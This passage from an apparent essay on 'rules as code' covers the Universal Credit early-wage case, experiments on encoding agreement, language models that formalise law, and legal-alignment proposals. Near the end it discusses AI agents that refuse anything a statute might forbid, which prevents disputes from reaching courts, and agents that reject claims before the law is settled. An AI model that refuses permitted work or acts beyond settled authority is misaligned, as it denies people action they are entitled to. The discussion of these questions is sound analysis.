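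This argument is strong against making code the only source of law, but weaker against giving code some lesser legal status. Agencies already turn judgments into manuals and software, and courts correct them when they get it wrong. The regress ends if the written judgment prevails whenever it conflicts with the code. Diver's rule is still safer, because nobody has to work out which parts of the code bind whom.

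### Readable code and convenient policies

Catala and RegelSpraak are designed to be readable by people who cannot program. Diver calls this readability a mirage. A reader who sees something close to ordinary prose may assume its words are open to argument, as a statute's are, even though the computer will execute them in only one way. He suggests that code aimed at citizens should look like code, so nobody mistakes it for the law.

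But lawyers can only check an encoding they can read, and Diver counts that checking as a benefit. A clear notice that the statute prevails would probably prevent most of the confusion while keeping the code readable. It would not address his other worry about readable code, that policymakers may come to think that anything they cannot express in it is not worth putting in the law.

This could happen even if code never has legal force. The Better Rules team found that rules are hard to encode when nobody planned for it, which implies that at least some policies should be made with encoding in mind. Ease of encoding would then give a minister a reason, unrelated to the families themselves, to choose help for families earning under a fixed sum over help for families in "serious hardship". Diver fears that legislators will gradually stop proposing policies that are hard to encode.

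Diver admits that this scenario is somewhat extreme, and he names no policy that a government dropped because it was hard to encode. The closest he comes to evidence is Denmark, whose standard for digital-ready legislation calls for simple rules and unambiguous terms, partly to reduce the need for officials' discretion. Preferring rules that suit computers is therefore government policy there, but this doesn't show whether the policy has made Danish law worse. Simple rules can also protect people from an official's prejudice.

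### Waddington's reply

Matthew Waddington, the Jersey drafter, thinks much of this criticism targets something he does not propose. In a 2020 research note that Diver quotes at length, he says rules as code is not really about automating legal decisions. He wants to mark up the logic that a drafter has already put into the text, so that people can follow it, trace each step to the statute and challenge it as they would a human reader's reasoning.

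He also separates what an Act says from what it means for a user's rights, which may depend on court decisions and other laws. Governments already publish statutes without attaching all the relevant judgments, and Waddington thinks an encoding can also be useful without them.

His office has built tools on this plan. A report to Jersey's States Assembly (2026) describes a free logic visualiser for drafters. The drafter writes out a provision's conditions and effect in "if-then" English, and the tool turns this into simple code and then into an interactive map. A drafter who tried it on the invented allowance would have to decide whether the parent or the child must earn less than 1,000, and could then fix the sentence before enactment. If a programmer makes the same decision after enactment, the law stays ambiguous and the programmer has chosen one reading of it.

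Waddington (2025), in *Issues with the use and coding of "may" in Commonwealth legislation*, is more ambitious about discretion than Mohun and Roberts were. He rejects the common assumption that rules as code suits only prescriptive laws that leave nothing to human judgement, and argues that coders can formalise provisions under which someone "may" do something. A program could establish that an official has the power to waive a limit, and then wait for the official to decide. Everything that matters to Diver about discretion would happen in the official's decision, not in the code.

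Diver and Waddington disagree much less than their general statements suggest. Diver welcomes logic checking and says Waddington's distinction between what an Act says and what it means is important. They differ mainly in how far they trust users to keep that distinction in mind. A parent who types in her income and reads "not eligible" will probably think she has learned something about her rights. Diver says that preventing this is largely a matter of design, and he leaves open whether a tool designed to make its limits clear would be less commercially appealing. Waddington's position is sound when drafters use the code in their own office, but it becomes harder to maintain once an agency uses the same code to run a claim form.

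### Universal Credit and the early wage

Britain's Universal Credit is a monthly benefit for people on low incomes, and the government designed it to be digital from the start. In 2023 Rosie Mears and Sophie Howes examined it for the Child Poverty Action Group, a charity, in *You Reap What You Code*. According to Diver's summary of their report, the system's rules differed in places from the legislation. Its design also prevented officials from using workarounds, such as accepting a claim earlier than usual when fairness required it. Mears and Howes thought better design could have avoided some of these problems.

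The government had meanwhile hired Novallex, a New Zealand firm, to produce a rules-as-code version of Universal Credit. A published encoding could help outsiders find where the system departs from the law, but it would not by itself give an official the power to make an exception.

That power was the issue in *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson*, which the Court of Appeal decided in June 2020. Four working single mothers received their wages monthly, near the end of their monthly assessment periods. When payday fell on a weekend or a bank holiday, their employers paid them early. The system then counted two wages in one period and none in the next, so their benefit varied sharply from month to month. They also lost money overall, because Universal Credit ignores part of a parent's earnings in each period, and they could not use that allowance in a period without wages. Danielle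 Johnson, a part-time school dinner lady, lost about £500 a year.

The High Court had decided that the department was misreading its own regulations, which the court thought allowed the department to match wages to the period in which people earned them. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that the regulations counted earnings in the period when the claimant received them. On that reading the code was right, and an error-free Catala version of the regulations would have produced the same result.

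The court faulted the department for refusing to make an exception. The department argued for clear rules that a computer could apply, and pointed to the cost and difficulty of changing the system. Lady Justice Rose accepted that courts rarely call such a decision irrational, but held that no reasonable minister would have left this problem unsolved. The results were arbitrary and worked against the benefit's aim of making work pay, and claimants could do little to avoid them. Automation gave the department a reason to keep a bad rule, though it did not cause the department to misapply that rule.

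The outcome supports Diver's insistence that courts must keep authority over the code, but it fits less well with the idea that the openness of legal language protects people. The mothers lost the argument about what the words meant, and won because English courts can review whether a minister has acted rationally. A court could apply the same test to a minister who published the rules as code. But irrationality is hard to prove, and most people who lose £500 a year will never find lawyers to bring such a case. In November 2020 the government amended the regulations so that the department could move one of the two wages into a different assessment period.

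## What encoding tests show, and whether AI that reads law as text escapes the critique

The High Court and the Court of Appeal read the same Universal Credit regulations differently, even after hearing lawyers argue both sides. Coders usually have less help interpreting the law. Since 2020, researchers have been measuring how much people, and more recently language models, agree when they encode the same law.

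### People encoding the same law

*Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment from late 2020 in which three research assistants with legal training encoded parts of the Australian Copyright Act. They used Turnip, a language in which coders define their terms and then write if-then rules about what the law requires, permits or prohibits. In the first week, they worked alone on four exceptions to copyright, covering research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and news reporting. In the second week, they spent two hours agreeing on key terms, then worked alone again on sections about what copyright covers and how people infringe it.

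Witt and colleagues measured the similarity between two coders' work by dividing the number of items the coders shared by the average number each had written. If one coder defined 60 terms and another 40, and ten were the same, the similarity would be 10 ÷ 50, or 20%. They measured this before and after tidying the files, for example by putting all the names in the present tense.

| | Terms, before tidying | Terms, after tidying | Rules, before tidying | Rules, after tidying |
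|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1, no discussion | 4.27% | 39.62% | 0% | 16.85% |
| Week 2, after agreeing on key terms | 57.64% | 84.86% | 1.01% | 38.72% |

These figures make the disagreement look larger than it is, because they compare how the coders wrote the rules rather than what the rules do. One coder wrote a single term for "research or study", while another split it into at least eight. Two programs can have no rule in common and still give the same answer in every case. The comparison between the weeks is also unreliable, since there were only three coders and each week covered different sections.

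Some of the differences were about law, though. Under the Act, anyone deciding whether a use for research is fair "shall" consider five matters. Two coders treated this as an obligation and the third did not. An Australian court has also considered "research" and "study" separately, so the coder who merged them may have departed from the case law. Coders noted that a human would have to interpret vague phrases such as "sufficient acknowledgment". That is a sensible way to handle open texture, but it leaves the hardest part of the rule outside the code.

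In *Digital distortions and interpretive choices*, Huggins, Witt and Burdon use "digital distortions" to mean gaps between a regulation and its code that come from choices like these. Their case study is the Australian ePayments Code. According to Digital Government Hub's summary, they conclude that encoding is never neutral and that coders should document their choices openly.

Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, tested whether finished software gives correct advice. In 2021 they gave 15 teams, mostly of students, up to five hours to turn an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code into an advice tool. The excerpt lists debts that people still owe after bankruptcy: debts from fraud and similar wrongdoing, family support, and student debt unless repaying it would cause "undue hardship". Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and the other six paired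 a computer scientist with a law student.

A person can have several of these debts, and courts assess each one separately. Nobody disputes this, so on Surden's account it should be easy to encode. Yet only two of the 15 tools encoded it correctly, one from each kind of team. Some tools stopped asking questions once a user reported owing child support, so a user who also had a student loan never learned whether bankruptcy might cancel it. Several teams of computer scientists thought that people who owed money for fraud could escape the debt by enrolling in school.

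Adding a law student didn't help much. Several of the law students explained the rule correctly, but the outlines or flowcharts they gave their partners left some paths unfinished, and the partners coded these documents as written. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing the software.

The teams also had to decide what to do with "undue hardship". None of the teams without a law student noticed that the phrase was ambiguous. Six passed it on to the user, two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one left out the exception. All the mixed teams noticed, but five of the six replaced the phrase with tests stricter than the ones courts apply, because they thought a computer needed a clear cutoff. Many of the law students used the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people with incomes above it. As Hildebrandt and Diver would expect,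 the law students knew that the standard was flexible but narrowed it to suit the machine, at the debtor's expense.

Escher and colleagues compare their set-up to a legal hackathon and warn against applying the results to large professional projects. We can therefore infer little from the error rate about a project like Catala, where lawyers and programmers work together for much longer. But it suggests that having a lawyer on the team is not enough to prevent errors. In the one mixed team that succeeded, the law student read court decisions aloud and learned how the program files fitted together, while the programmer kept asking questions about the law. The computer scientists' confidence is also worrying, since 15 of the 19 would have let court clerks record their tool's output as the official outcome of a case, compared with none of the six law students.

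### What agreement would prove

Suppose three coders had encoded Universal Credit in 2019 and all had counted wages in the period when people earned them. They would have agreed with one another and with the High Court, but a year later the Court of Appeal would have shown all three to be wrong. Comparing coders' work is a good way to catch slips, but agreement may only mean that people with similar training read a text alike.

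Coders in Australia can't ask a court in advance what a statute means. Witt and colleagues explain that the constitution allows courts there to rule only when someone's actual right, duty or liability is at stake. Until such a case arises, the coders of a new statute have to predict how a court would interpret it.

### Language models as coders

Researchers usually grade a language model's code against code or answers that people wrote from the same law. Graus (2026), in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, did this with 95 decision models from the Dutch government website where people check whether they need an environmental permit. One of them checks whether someone must notify the authorities before building a wind turbine. Graus had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 write its own versions from the legal text, and on average these gave the official result in 51–53% of the test scenarios.

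That score is dated. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, and Graus had switched off GPT-5.1's step-by-step reasoning. A more durable finding is that code closely resembling the official version did not always produce the same results.

A newer experiment shows that a high score can be misleading. Korean listed companies state in their annual reports whether they are small or medium-sized enterprises, a status that brings tax and procurement advantages. In *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, Jinhyung Bae collected 10,901 of these statements, covering the financial years 2015 to 2023. In November 2026 Bae had four language models write rules for deciding whether a company has this status, and compared the results with the companies' statements and with the results of a rule Bae had written by hand.

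When given exactly the right provisions, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote rules that matched Bae's own rule in 98.9% of cases, but matched the companies' statements in only 89.0%. Bae's rule matched those statements in 89.1%. Grading the model only against Bae's rule would have made it look nearly perfect. It would also have overstated the benefit of giving the model the law. Rules written with the law agreed with Bae's rule 5.0 percentage points more often than rules written without any legal text, but agreed with the companies' statements only 2.4 points more often.

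Bae looked at 60 of the disagreements that make up the remaining 11%, and most seemed to come from missing facts, such as who owned the company, rather than misreadings. Companies can also be wrong about their own status. But one source of disagreement was the meaning of the law. A reform let companies that had outgrown the new limits keep their old status until 31 March 2018. The text doesn't make clear whether they could then have the usual three-year grace period as well. The answer changes the result in 189 cases, and in 130 of them the company's statement fits the view that it could not have the grace period.

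Bae found no court or ministry decision on the point. The statements are evidence of how companies applied the rule, and Bae accepts that only a court could say what the rule means. Even this evidence is sensitive to errors in the data, because the split was close until Bae corrected them.

Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, do without an answer key. They had nine language models formalise ten provisions of EU law and then searched for cases in which any two versions gave different results. The method is easiest to see with the invented allowance. Let C mean that the parent lives with the child, E that wages earned in the month are below 1,000, and P that wages paid in the month are below 1,000. Two coders might write:

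```
A = C AND E
B = C AND P
```

The formula A ⊕ B ("A or B, but not both") is true exactly when the two programs disagree. A solver finds the smallest sets of facts that make it true, and here there are two. In the first, C and E are true and P is false, which means the parent has received an early wage. In the second, C and P are true and E is false. A language model turns each set into a short story about a particular person, which a lawyer can judge without reading code.

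Vernie and Grabmair found that versions with a very similar structure still gave different answers in many cases. On Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, the models split over whether the police may use an AI system that sorts people by race from biometric data. Legal commentators also disagree about this. A weakness of the method is that it relies on another language model to match terms that mean the same thing in two versions, and there is no agreed standard for checking the matches.

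Mohun and Roberts worried that automatic translation would let lawyers and programmers skip the argument over what a rule means. Comparing several automatic translations could bring some of that argument back. If a ministry compared translations of a draft law, it could discover the early wage before any parent lost money, and decide what it wanted the law to do. Agreement between nine models would be less reassuring, because they probably learned from much of the same text.

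### Systems that read the law themselves

An agency can also use a language model on the text of a law without turning it into code. Without first defining "lives with", it could give the model the text of the allowance and a letter from a parent whose child spends alternate weeks with each parent, and ask whether the parent who wrote the letter qualifies.

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, want to use this ability to make AI systems safer. They use the term legal alignment for research on designing AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods of interpretation. An AI system that writes advertisements, for example, would avoid fraudulent claims, as a human marketer must, even if the law of fraud does not formally apply to it. Rules as code has a different aim, mainly to publish rules and calculate results, but both raise the question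 of who decides what a legal text means.

In January 2026, Kolt and colleagues argued that law is more legitimate than the principles AI companies write for their models. Companies write these principles with little public scrutiny, whereas democratic legislatures make law in public and answer to voters. Kolt and colleagues also argued that law offers more guidance on hard cases. They complained that a model told to "uphold fairness" had only a few short scenarios to show what this meant. Lawyers facing a hard case can compare it with earlier ones, follow conventions for reading statutes, or ask what purpose a rule serves. Kolt and colleagues think models could learn to do the same when their written principles don't settle a case.

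In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe and colleagues make a narrower proposal that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should obey core parts of constitutional and criminal law, and refuse when the people they work for ask them to break it. They would also change the law to place duties directly on AI systems. Kolt and colleagues leave this open and say legal alignment does not depend on giving AI systems legal rights.

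He and colleagues tested some legal methods in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They took 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and had a panel of language models judge them under written principles. The judgements became more consistent when the researchers rewrote ambiguous principles or told the models to follow a particular method of interpretation.

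The experiment supports the claim that legal methods can steer a model. But consistency has the same limits here as among human coders, because a panel can agree on a reading that a court would reject. Rewriting a principle until nobody disagrees about it also disambiguates it, so whoever rewrites it settles in advance what a judge might have wanted to leave open.

### Which objections remain

Hildebrandt has commented on language models directly. Pasquale's article and Diver's *Digisprudence* predate ChatGPT, so applying them to language models takes some inference.

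Much of the case against code depends on coders having to choose one meaning for ambiguous text. Pasquale objects that code tries to remove the flexibility of legal language, and Hildebrandt that coders must fix a meaning before anyone has seen the facts. Both objections are weak against a model that reads the statute alongside the parent's letter. The model still has to pick a reading if it decides the claim, but so does a human official. Unlike the program for the invented allowance, the model can also point out that the text allows another reading.

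In the Radboud University interview *Computer output always lags behind; law is forward-looking*, Hildebrandt gives her own objection to AI systems: "You can't train an AI system on future data." She warns that relying on such systems could fossilise the law. Judges have to adapt the law to new circumstances while respecting the expectations that earlier decisions created, and she thinks a system trained on past decisions will tend to repeat them.

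Kolt and colleagues answer that law changes through its own institutions, so a system designed to follow the law should follow those changes too. This works well for amendments, provided the system looks up the current text. If the legislature raises the income limit to 1,200, nobody has to rewrite a program. Models can also err by favouring newer law. Bae cites a test of nine language models on 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from around the time of a major reform, in which the models leaned strongly towards the newer law.

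Changes in how courts read an unchanged text are harder for AI to handle. A model that always follows past readings would fossilise the law, as Hildebrandt says. A model trained on old text could still propose a new reading, but it would have no authority to adopt it. Judges may depart from earlier decisions because the constitution gives them that power and other courts can correct them. Better models would produce better arguments for a new reading, but a court would still have to accept it.

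Hildebrandt's point about scale leads to another objection. A country's many officials and judges read a doubtful provision in different ways until a higher court decides. If they all relied on the same model, its reading could prevail everywhere at once. Robodebt, an Australian system for recovering welfare payments, gives an idea of the damage this could do. Because of legal errors in its software, the government claimed hundreds of thousands of debts that people did not owe, and later settled a class action for more than A$1.8 billion.

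Legal alignment doesn't remove this risk, because someone has to choose the method of interpretation. The options Kolt and colleagues list include textualism, which follows the wording of the law, and purposivism, which follows its aim. A textualist model might count the early wage in the month it arrived, while a purposivist one might count it in the month the parent worked for it. If a company makes that choice for all its users, the objection that Kolt and colleagues raise against company-written principles also applies to their own proposal. They leave open who should choose which country's law a system follows, and mention legislators, courts, developers and users as candidates.

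Diver's worry about immediacy also applies to AI agents, which can sign a contract or reject a claim before any court has considered the matter. Kolt and colleagues suggest borrowing from the law of agency, which sometimes requires people who act for others to ask for clarification first. That would help if the system recognised that the law was unclear. The computer scientists in Escher's teams did not recognise this, and their software looked just as certain as if the law had been clear.

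Refusals by AI agents can also be a problem. People often act on a disputed reading of the law and defend it in court afterwards, which gives courts the chance to rule. If AI agents refused to do anything a statute might forbid, some of these disputes would never arise. Ződi and Bódig noticed the same effect in technology that makes rules impossible to break. O'Keefe and colleagues would largely avoid it if their agents refused only clear violations of the core laws they have in mind.

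A language model can write a legal justification for rejecting a claim, which Hildebrandt found missing from benefits software. Kolt and colleagues want AI systems to provide such justifications, but they admit that the available methods often fail to show why a model produced its answer. This may not matter much in an appeal, because a court can decide whether the stated reason is legally valid, as it does with a human official whose private motives it cannot see. It matters more to an auditor who wants to know whether something improper, such as claimants' names, affected thousands of decisions.

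Pasquale would still ask who pays when the model is wrong. Kolt and colleagues say that legal alignment is not mainly about liability, so the answer has to come from elsewhere in the law. The tax office disowned its letter to Mr Pintarich on the ground that no official had decided anything, and it could make the same argument about a letter from a language model.
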